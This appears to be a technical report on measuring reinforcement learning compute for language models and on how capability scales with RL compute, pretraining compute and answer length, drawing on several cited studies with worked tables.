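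The true figure could be far below the limit, because Cheng and colleagues report the maximum response length but not the mean. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* gives mean lengths of 2,200 and 3,000 tokens for two other RL runs on reasoning tasks. Olmo 3's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The table repeats the calculation for these lengths at 8N operations per token.

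| Mean response length (tokens) | Total tokens | RL compute (FLOP) | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 3.6 × 10^9 | 4.0 × 10^20 | 0.013% |
| 3,000 | 4.9 × 10^9 | 5.5 × 10^20 | 0.018% |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^21 | 0.06% |
| 16,384 (the maximum) | 2.7 × 10^10 | 3.0 × 10^21 | 0.10% |

The estimate grows more than sevenfold from the shortest mean response length to the longest, but only by half from 8N to 12N. Measuring length once partway through the run wouldn't be enough, because Cheng and colleagues found that responses grew longer during training, which made each step take more GPU-hours. The developer needs to add up the tokens from its logs.

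### Converting between FLOP and GPU-hours

Developers often know their GPU-hours better than their FLOP. The conversion is

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the difficult input, and it is usually much lower in RL than in pretraining. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning in their training cost estimates, and give 5–20% for RL in their main text.

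Generation is the main reason for the difference. To write the next token in each of 128 rollouts, a processor reads all the model's parameters from memory and uses each one for only 128 tokens before reading them again. A training step can use each parameter for many thousands of tokens at once. The processor therefore often has to wait for memory during generation, while training makes fuller use of its capacity for arithmetic. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) found that generation was substantially more expensive than the training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though generation takes only about a third as many operations per token.

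Mixture-of-experts models can make the problem worse. Qwen3-235B-A22B sends each token to 8 of the 128 experts (groups of parameters) in each layer. With 128 rollouts in progress, an average expert handles only eight tokens at a time, but the processors still have to read nearly all the experts. Using only some experts for each token therefore reduces the number of operations much more than it reduces the time.

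In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, 64 of 80 GPUs generated rollouts and 16 updated the model. If the model trained once on every token, the generating GPUs performed only a quarter of the operations, and each updating GPU performed about twelve times as many operations as each generating GPU. Filtering would narrow that difference because the model would train on fewer tokens.

When RL and pretraining run on the same processors at the same numerical precision, the ratio of their utilisations determines how many operations an hour of RL involves compared with an hour of pretraining.

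| RL utilisation | Pretraining utilisation | FLOP in an RL hour relative to a pretraining hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 1.33 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.33 |
| 5% | 35% | 0.14 |

If RL runs at 10% utilization and pretraining at 30%, equal GPU-hours mean that RL performed one-third as many operations as pretraining. A developer could then say it had used "as much RL as pretraining" when RL made up only a quarter of the total FLOP. If the developer meant equal FLOP, RL would have taken three-quarters of the GPU-hours. xAI gave no unit for its claim about Grok 4, so it could mean either.

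Khatri and colleagues write that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. That percentage is a ratio of GPU-hours, 100,000 divided by the 2,664,000 that DeepSeek reported for pretraining V3. DeepSeek's pretraining averaged about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. Its H800 processors have a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so RL at 10% utilisation would have averaged about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per GPU-hour. On that assumption, RL used about 1.1% as many operations as pretraining.

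GPU-hours can also provide a rough check on a token count. The curves that Cheng and colleagues fitted to their results suggest that the 200 steps took about 4,000 GPU-hours. If their processors had the same peak rate as an H800, 10% utilisation would give 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or a mean response of about 7,800 tokens at 8N FLOP per token. With utilisation anywhere from 5% to 20%, the mean could lie between 3,900 and 15,500 tokens. The hours are therefore consistent with the limit of 16,384 tokens but can't replace the missing token count.

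## Whether capability rises predictably with reinforcement learning compute

An accurate count of RL compute helps a reader estimate a model's capability only if capability depends predictably on that compute. Scaling laws describe such a relationship for pretraining, and since late 2025 several groups have looked for an equivalent in RL. They have found smooth curves that a developer can extrapolate slightly beyond its own data, but the groups disagree about the shape of the curves, and a curve fitted to one training setup does not apply to another.

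### An S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, on Nvidia's GB200 processors, looking for a formula that would predict the result of a long RL run from its early part. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They set aside 1,000 of the roughly 53,000 problems, and after every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these sixteen times. The average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

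R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point. R0 is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its gain from R0 to A, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. To make 90% of its gain, a run needs nine times Cmid if B = 1 and three times Cmid if B = 2.

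For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then kept training to 100,000. The later results stayed close to the forecast, which had a ceiling of 0.645. They did the same with Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 17 billion active parameters, fitting the curve to 16,000 GPU-hours and training to 45,000, or 2.8 times as far.

The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the form of the curve. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, which here would be R = A − D ÷ C^B, with D a constant. Fitted to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Excluding the data from before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the measured pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The two formulas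 become nearly identical at high compute, so a power law fitted only to the late part of a run does recover the right ceiling, but by then a forecast is of little use.

### What changes the ceiling and what changes the speed

A fitted curve describes one model, one set of problems and one training recipe. Khatri and colleagues repeated one run three times to see how much the ceiling varied by chance, and chose a margin of 0.02. Several changes to the recipe had much larger effects.

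In the early experiments, calculating the model's final layer at 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 because it reduced the mismatch between the generation and training software. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into parameter updates, also raised the ceiling substantially. Three ways of normalising the advantages performed about equally well.

The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings of these runs were all within 0.02 of each other, and the runs differed mainly in speed. The higher precision, which added nine points in the early experiments, made almost no difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, though it still helped Scout. So an outsider can't estimate a ceiling by adding up the known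 effects of a developer's choices.

The evidence is less clear on one important choice, how to coordinate rollout generation with training. Many developers generate a batch of rollouts, train on it, and then generate the next. PipelineRL, a newer method, generates rollouts continuously and sends each update to the generating processors as soon as it is ready. The paper's main text says PipelineRL reaches about the same ceiling much faster, but an appendix lists it among the few choices that change the ceiling. Part of the speedup comes from less idle time, so the advantage would be smaller if compute were measured in FLOP.

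Larger models, longer rollouts and larger batches all raised the ceiling. The table gives some of the fitted values.

| Run | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Same, with longer rollouts | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Same, with larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| ScaleRL, Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

On these curves, the standard run had made 79% of its eventual gain by 5,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer rollouts had made only 18%. Comparing them at that point would have favored the run with the lower ceiling. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth as much RL compute, so ranking the two by RL GPU-hours could easily put them in the wrong order.

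Some runs stop following the curve. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more rollouts hit the length limit. At the standard batch size, runs usually deteriorated when 10–15% of rollouts were cut off, and they did not recover without intervention. RL compute that a developer uses after a run starts to deteriorate raises the declared total and may lower the model's performance.

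These ceilings apply to problems of the kind used in training. Scores on the AIME, which was outside the training set, also rose with compute. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising early while the pass rate on problems held out from the training set kept improving. A smooth curve on a developer's own problems is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of tasks. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, each subject had its own curve, with halfway points at about 2,900 and 1,700 GPU-hours respectively.

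### Straight lines and power laws

Other groups describe the relationship with simpler formulas. OpenAI's 2024 chart shows o1 improving steadily with more RL compute, plotted on a logarithmic axis where equal distances represent equal multiples of compute. OpenAI also said in the announcement that the constraints on scaling RL differ substantially from those on scaling pretraining, but did not specify them. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, calculates from OpenAI's results that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to produce the same gain as a 100-fold increase in test-time compute.

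Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that a commercial reasoning model's pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, grows log-linearly with RL compute. Every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. The same pattern holds for pass@16, the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts. Meta measured both on the training problems, where a model can improve partly by memorising answers, but a second chart shows accuracy also rising on tasks outside the training data. Meta reports compute in RL steps and gives neither the slope nor the compute per step, so outsiders cannot reuse the trend line.

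*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studies small models trained on human chess games and then with RL on chess puzzles, a setup that takes little enough compute to repeat the whole process dozens of times. Few of the runs went on long enough to level off, and the ceiling cannot be determined without that part of the curve. Only the 20-million-parameter model had enough data to fit a sigmoid. The researchers therefore fitted the sigmoid's tangent, a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and they present it as a local approximation. On easy puzzles, the stronger models were already close to the ceiling, and the fitted lines became flatter.

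A third formula comes from *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which works with the error rate, 1 minus the pass rate:

log(error rate) = −k × log(C) + E

This is a power law. With k = 0.2, for example, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by 0.63. The study fitted it to RL runs on seven Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and scored them on 500 held-out mathematics problems. E is a constant for each model, and k depends on the number of parameters N:

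k(N) = Kmax ÷ (1 + N0 ÷ N)

Larger models have a larger k, so they learn more from the same proportional increase in compute, but k levels off towards Kmax as models grow. The researchers accurately predicted k for the 72-billion-parameter model using only the models up to 32 billion parameters. The same formula, with different constants, also fitted Llama 3 models with an R² above 0.99. (R² is the share of the variation in the scores that a curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.) The largest Llama model peaked at roughly 50% accuracy on the held-out problems, compared with 59% for the largest Qwen model, which is about the same size.

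This study's FLOP counts cover only the updates. Doubling every count would shift all the points equally along the logarithmic axis, which would change E but not k. Anyone who put a complete RL total into the published formula would therefore predict too low an error rate.

### How far a forecast can go

An invented run shows how little these formulas differ at first and how much they differ later. Suppose the true curve is a sigmoid with R0 = 0.30, A = 0.70, B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours. After 10,000 GPU-hours the pass rate is

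0.30 + 0.40 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.50

At the halfway point, the slope of a sigmoid against the natural logarithm of compute is (A − R0) × B ÷ 4, which here is 0.10. The tangent line is therefore

0.50 + 0.10 × ln(C ÷ 10,000)

A power law in the error rate with the same value and slope at that point has k = 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.2. The table extends all three.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Sigmoid | Straight line in log compute | Power law in error rate |
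|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 40,000 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The three forecasts are within half a percentage point at twice the compute, which is less than the noise in most benchmarks, but they are 26 points apart at a hundred times the compute. The straight line passes 1 before 2 million GPU-hours, which is impossible for a pass rate. The power law stays below 1, but it assumes that the model will eventually solve everything.

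The example also shows why a ratio between two models' RL compute is hard to interpret. On the sigmoid, a tenfold increase from 1,000 GPU-hours adds 16 points, while a tenfold increase from 100,000 adds 3. OpenAI's statement that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1 could correspond to a large gain or a small one.

Cheng and colleagues compared the sigmoid and the straight line on the Qwen3-14B runs whose compute was estimated in the previous section. They trained one copy of the model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. After fitting both curves to the first 200 steps, they trained each model to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours. They scored the models on public benchmarks in mathematics, coding and planning, a harder test than held-out problems from the training set.

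The two curves were almost indistinguishable up to step 200. The paper reports an R² above 0.99 "on average". This seems to refer to the fit to the average score over five benchmarks, because the R² values for single benchmarks range from about 0.85 to 0.99. Average scores vary more smoothly than scores on single benchmarks, so a good fit to the average does not mean that a forecaster can predict each benchmark.

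Forecasts beyond step 200 were reliable for mathematics and for the average score, but less so for coding and planning. Neither formula was more accurate overall. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The model also trained on code began to level off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores and the sigmoid predicted them better. Adding code problems, which made the training set about a tenth larger, was enough to change which formula gave the better forecast.

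The fitted ceilings were much less dependable than the short forecasts. For mathematics-only training, the sigmoid's ceiling was 100% both on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, where the model scored only about 35%. For the model that also trained on code, the same LiveCodeBench scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. The ceilings differed because later steps took more GPU-hours than early ones, which changed the shape of the curve. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating these values as real limits on performance.

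They also suggest why both formulas fit. In a simplified mathematical model of RL, where training shifts probability towards strategies that work, the pass rate follows neither formula exactly, but both approximate it over a short enough interval, with an error that shrinks roughly as the square of the interval's width. A close fit is therefore expected, and is only weak evidence of which formula will hold later.

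### Comparison with pretraining laws

The published experiments differ in almost every respect that matters to someone comparing them.

| Source | Models given RL | Compute unit | Formula | Test of the forecast | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion parameters; Llama 4 Scout | GPU-hours | Sigmoid | 2 to 2.8 times the fitted compute | Held-out training problems |
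| *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, up to 72 billion | FLOP, updates only | Power law in error rate | Later steps; a larger model | Held-out training problems |
| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | Chess models, 20 to 680 million; one 1-billion mathematics model | FLOP | Straight line in log compute | Chess runs left out of the fit | Separate puzzles |
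| Meta | Muse Spark | Steps | Straight line in log compute | None reported | Training problems; other tasks |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | GPU-hours; steps | Sigmoid and straight line | Almost 2 times | Public benchmarks |

Pretraining laws also depend on data and methods, but they predict loss, which developers can measure the same way for any model on the same text. RL has no comparable measure, because a pass rate depends on how hard the problems are. A developer could raise every ceiling in this section by choosing easier problems. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* therefore cautions that its constants have no universal meaning.

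Researchers who train game-playing agents have tried to get around this problem. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a measure called intrinsic performance, which is the minimum compute needed to train an agent that performs as well as the one being tested. It converts scores from different games into a common unit. The researchers who ran the Qwen2.5 experiments looked for an equivalent measure for large language models but did not find one.

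The base model also matters. Cheng and colleagues gave Google's Gemma-3-12B the same mathematics training as Qwen3-14B, with the same number of steps and rollouts. Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 14% to 33%, while Gemma's rose from 26% to 28%. Part of the difference may be because the Qwen model had only been pretrained, while the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned. The chess study found that models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, which matters for combining pretraining and RL compute.

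The mix of tasks had an effect of similar size. The Qwen model that also trained on code reached 46% on the AIME after 200 steps, 13 points more than the one trained on mathematics alone, although both had generated the same number of rollouts. According to the fitted lines, each doubling of GPU-hours added about 6.6 points for the first model and 3.9 for the second.

More RL compute can also make a model worse at tasks outside its training. After mathematics training, Qwen's score fell from 31% to 23% on a test of calling software tools in a required format, and from 66% to 60% on a test of following instructions. In one case the model made the correct tool call and then invented further exchanges with the tool. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, RL had almost no benefit outside mathematics, and larger models became worse at logic puzzles. These models trained on a narrow set of problems, whereas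 a commercial developer would include tool use and instruction following in its RL.

The present formulas are mainly useful to developers for forecasting. A company that has fitted a curve to the first half of a run can predict the second half fairly well, and it can use small runs to choose between recipes. An outsider who knows only the final RL compute can't make these predictions, because the formula has four other constants that they don't know. Khatri and colleagues leave laws that cover pretraining compute, model size and RL data to future work.

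### New abilities or better odds

Enough RL compute could make up for weak pretraining if RL can teach a model to solve problems its base model could not solve at all. If RL only makes the model more likely to solve problems the base model could already solve occasionally, pretraining limits what more RL compute can achieve. Researchers try to determine which is true by giving the base model and the RL-trained model many attempts at each problem.

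Suppose a base model has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 0.5%, but its pass@1024, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, is 1 − 0.995^1024, or about 99%. If RL raises the chance of success on each attempt to 60%, pass@1 rises from 0.5% to 60%, while pass@1024 rises only from about 99% to nearly 100%. If RL also makes the model abandon an approach that occasionally solved some other problem, pass@1024 can fall even as pass@1 rises.

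According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions when both had enough attempts, and argued that RL mainly sharpens existing patterns of reasoning. Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion the same year. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model an unusually long RL run, about 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported that it found problem-solving methods that the base model lacked.

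Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one model. The table compares Qwen3-14B before and after RL on mathematics.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
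| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The AIME results should carry little weight. Each year's set has 30 problems, and each change in pass@1024 comes from two of them. Of the two problems that were lost after RL, the base model had solved one only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once, so chance could easily explain the difference. The gain on BoxNet, where a model plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets, is more substantial. The most striking case is Gemma, which went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749 on one BoxNet problem.

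Even that does not prove the ability was new. With no successes in 1,024 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in their simplified model, RL can raise or lower pass@1024 just by changing how often a language model uses each strategy it already has. Checking only final answers also complicates this, because a model that makes enough attempts will sometimes get the right answer by faulty reasoning.

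The researchers also used another language model to classify the approach in sixteen responses to each of 240 questions, before and after RL. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the responses after RL used an approach that did not appear in any of the base model's sixteen responses to that question. However, sixteen responses is a small sample, and an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from it 44% of the time.

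Chess allows a more direct test because researchers can calculate the probability a model assigns to each legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, RL on easy puzzles mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also reinforced wrong moves on hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger models while pass@1 improved. After RL, these models' written analysis covered more alternative moves but did not look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of play longer than five moves.

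On this evidence, RL in small experiments mostly raises the odds of solutions the model could already produce, and occasionally brings out solutions so rare that it makes little practical difference whether they are called new or old. Raising the odds can still make a model much more capable. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it about 60% of the time. Meta reports that pass@16 rose along with pass@1 for Muse Spark, which suggests that a large developer can improve reliability without losing variety, at least on its own training problems and with only sixteen attempts.

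It is still unknown whether the balance changes when RL uses much more compute. The RL run behind the pass@1024 comparison used at most about 0.2% as much compute as the model's pretraining. No published experiment has compared a base model with its RL-trained version at anything near the one-to-one ratio of RL to pretraining compute that xAI reported for Grok 4.

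## Predicting capability from pretraining compute, RL compute and answer length

When pretraining and RL compute are declared separately, readers need a way to combine the two numbers to predict capability. Most of the RL curves in the previous section start from a fixed base model, so they don't show how to do this. In July 2026, a group studying chess-playing models published a formula that uses compute from both stages. It omits answer length, although Toby Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in answer length improves capability more than a tenfold increase in RL compute.

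### A joint law from chess

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* copies the training of a reasoning model on a small scale, using chess. The researchers pretrained models on human games from Lichess, writing each move as four tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on puzzle solutions preceded by lists of possible continuations, which serve as written reasoning. Finally, they trained the models with RL on puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if a model found every move of the solution.

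They pretrained ten sizes of model, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the law to RL runs on four of them, with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million. Starting RL from different points in pretraining gave them 36 combinations of the two stages. One formula covers them all:

pass rate = f(loss) + g(parameters, tokens) × log10(RL compute ÷ 10^20)

At 10^20 FLOP of RL the logarithm is zero, so f(loss) is the pass rate at that amount of RL. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds g, and each tenfold decrease subtracts it. For puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the researchers found

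f(loss) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 × loss)

On this curve, after 10^20 FLOP of RL, a model with a pretraining loss of 0.50 would solve 24% of the puzzles, and one with a loss of 0.45 would solve 43%. The researchers estimate that loss on chess games cannot fall below about 0.41, so even a model with unlimited pretraining would solve only about 68% of the puzzles after this amount of RL.

The gain per tenfold increase in RL, g, depends mainly on the number of pretraining tokens. In fits that each left out one model size, ten times as many tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to g, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4. More pretraining therefore raises both the pass rate at a given amount of RL and the gain from further RL, so readers can't estimate the gain from 10^25 FLOP of RL without knowing about the model's pretraining.

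To test the law, the researchers predicted each run's result from the other 35. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the measured loss, and 1.9 points when they estimated the loss from the numbers of parameters and tokens. It would therefore be useful to declare the loss as well as the FLOP. When they predicted the results of all the 680-million-parameter models from the smaller models alone, the error rose to 4.8 points, even though the 680-million-parameter models were only about three times as large as the next largest.

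Readers could not use the same fitted f for several companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The researchers also used the law to estimate how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. For each model size and budget, they tried about 400 splits and kept the one with the highest predicted pass rate. The predicted best share for RL was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model did. In the actual runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

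At small budgets, the base model is so weak that starting RL earlier doesn't make up for the missing pretraining. As compute grows, pretraining loss nears its floor and falls more slowly, so RL becomes the better use of an extra FLOP. A developer could miss the best split between pretraining and RL by several percentage points with little effect on the result. The best split also depends on how performance is measured. When the models had sixteen attempts at each puzzle, more pretraining often helped more than the same compute spent on RL.

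These percentages are a poor guide to how a commercial developer should divide its compute. Chess notation has a vocabulary of 81 tokens, a program can check every move, and a player needs no knowledge of the world. The pretraining data also consist entirely of chess, which is what the researchers test the model on. Ten times as many tokens cut the part of the loss due to limited data by a factor of 4.8, whereas a standard estimate for ordinary text gives a factor of 1.9. The best split depends on how quickly the gains from pretraining shrink, so it could be quite different for language.

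The experiments were also small, with neither stage using more than about 10^20 FLOP, a millionth of the compute used to train a model at the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The researchers write that their exponents are not quantitative predictions for language models, and that the trend towards more RL may change at larger scales.

They found the same pattern outside chess. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages, and took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. After fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems, the checkpoints with lower loss scored higher and improved faster. This supports the general form of the law, but testing only one model size provides little evidence about the best split.

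The law has no term for answer length. During RL, the chess models could write at most 3,072 tokens per response, and commercial reasoning models write many times more.

### How much RL compute is worth in answer length

Ord compared RL compute with test-time compute using the slopes of OpenAI's two charts of o1's AIME accuracy. The horizontal axes originally had no numbers, but a later version shows that each covers roughly a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more test-time compute and from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute.

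The RL line is about half as steep as the test-time compute line. On a logarithmic scale, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching the gain from 100 times more test-time compute takes about 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more RL compute. That figure rounds the slope to exactly half. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in RL compute, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times more.

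In OpenAI's chart for o3, which covers a longer range, accuracy on a version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the slope for o1. Ord also found that o3, with ten times o1's RL compute, needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, as expected from the slopes, since the square root of ten is about three.

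Ord found the same threefold saving between o3 and GPT-5 on a set of software tasks and on GPQA Diamond. This would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but he inferred that increase from the pattern itself, so the comparison only weakly supports the rule.

Ord thinks RL scales badly because it provides so little information. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, while in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

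The slopes describe increases in RL after a model has learned to reason. For the step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, Ord argues that most of the gain came from longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them to estimate its score at the older model's answer length. He credited RL with the difference between that estimate and the older model's score, and longer answers with the rest of the gain.

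| Benchmark | Gain at the older model's answer length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. RL may have added little to the cost of training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but users have to pay for those tokens on every question to get its best score.

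### Objections to Ord's comparison

The table's division of the gains between RL and longer answers is partly an accounting choice. Longer answers help because RL taught the model to use them, and the older model would not have gained 45 points on the Mock AIME by writing 30 times as much. Ord accepts this and says RL unlocked the benefit of longer answers. The table is therefore better evidence of who pays for the improvement, and when, than of what caused it.

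Epoch AI's researchers used the same data and attributed about half the gain to RL. They compared the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, to those of the older model and attributed the whole improvement to training. But even with reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers about twice as long as the older model's, so their estimate for RL includes some of the benefit of longer answers. Both estimates also assume that nothing else important changed between the two releases.

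Ord's slopes come mainly from one mathematics competition. He takes them to be the middle part of an S-shaped curve, so they would not hold near the top of the curve. Khatri and colleagues found that models learn at different speeds under different training recipes, so another developer's slope could be steeper or shallower. But Ord argues that rival companies' models are about as good as OpenAI's, which suggests that none of these companies gets much more out of RL than OpenAI does.

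Redwood Research argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that models may cost more to run because they take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. Suppose one agent uses $2 of compute on a job that takes a person an hour, and its successor uses $16 on an eight-hour job. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but the cost per hour of human work hasn't changed. A reported answer length is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what task the model was doing.

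The extra compute needed to run the model can also be temporary. If a developer trains its next model on the shortest correct solutions, that model could reach the same score with fewer tokens, and part of the former test-time compute would then count as training compute.

The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord considers that roughly equivalent to 1,000 times more test-time compute, and therefore to 1,000,000 times more RL compute. In November 2025 he concluded that developers could still afford to increase RL compute another tenfold or hundredfold, after which gains would no longer be cheap. Capability kept rising through 2026, but pretraining loss also fell quickly that year, so the results don't show whether he was right about RL.

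### Models that improve beyond their training length

Predicting a model's score from answer length requires knowing both how the score rises with length and where the rise stops. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that stop improving at the largest amount of compute they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. He calls the ability to keep improving "compute extrapolation".

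Suppose a model wrote at most 100,000 tokens per problem during RL. Letting it write up to a million tokens in use improves its results further only if compute extrapolation works. Tillman thinks that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did not benefit from writing more than they had during RL, and that developers began to overcome this limit only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects the largest effects where a model can easily recognise partial progress, as in mathematics or hacking.

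Tillman measures from a point N, chosen so that 99% of training compute went to tasks that each used N FLOP or less. He sets N this way because a model learns little from a single task, so one exceptionally long training task should not change the result. He describes a model by two numbers, a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the improvement beyond N divided by the improvement that the trend below N would predict. If a tenfold increase in test-time compute added 30 points below N, and the next tenfold increase adds 15, the slope is 0.5.

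Compute extrapolation makes published test scores less informative about what a model can do. An evaluator who stops at N may find that a model can't complete a dangerous task, while someone who pays for 100 times as much compute finds that it can. Tillman notes that outsiders can rarely detect compute extrapolation because developers don't publish how much compute each training task used. For the same reason, outsiders have little direct evidence for his account of when developers learned to do it.

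### Two models with the same total

A hypothetical example combines these estimates. Models A and B come from the same developer and year, have the same number of active parameters, and each took 10^26 FLOP to train.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (FLOP) | 9 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| RL (FLOP) | 1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Total (FLOP) | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| Answer length on a mathematics test | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |

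A reader who sees only total compute has to predict the same capability for A and B. The separate figures show that A used 1.8 times as much pretraining compute as B, while B used five times as much RL compute as A.

Ord roughly converts these differences into points on a test like the AIME. In the middle of the range, a tenfold increase in test-time compute adds about 30 points. He estimates that a tenfold increase adds about 15 points for RL compute and about 45 for pretraining compute.

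A's advantage from pretraining: 45 × log10(1.8) ≈ 11.5 points

B's advantage from RL: 15 × log10(5) ≈ 10.5 points

B's advantage from answer length: 30 × log10(4) ≈ 18 points

Without answer length, A leads by about one point, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. With the stated lengths included, B leads by 17 points. Nearly all of B's predicted lead comes from its answers being four times as long, which also makes each answer cost four times as much.

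Which of the two models ranks higher on training compute depends on how much pretraining compute a unit of RL compute is worth. Nobody has measured this exchange rate at this scale. The table shows the effect of halving or doubling it.

| Value of a tenfold increase in RL compute | Predicted result at equal answer length |
|---|---|
| 7.5 points | A ahead by about 6 |
| 15 points | A ahead by about 1 |
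| 30 points | B ahead by about 9 |

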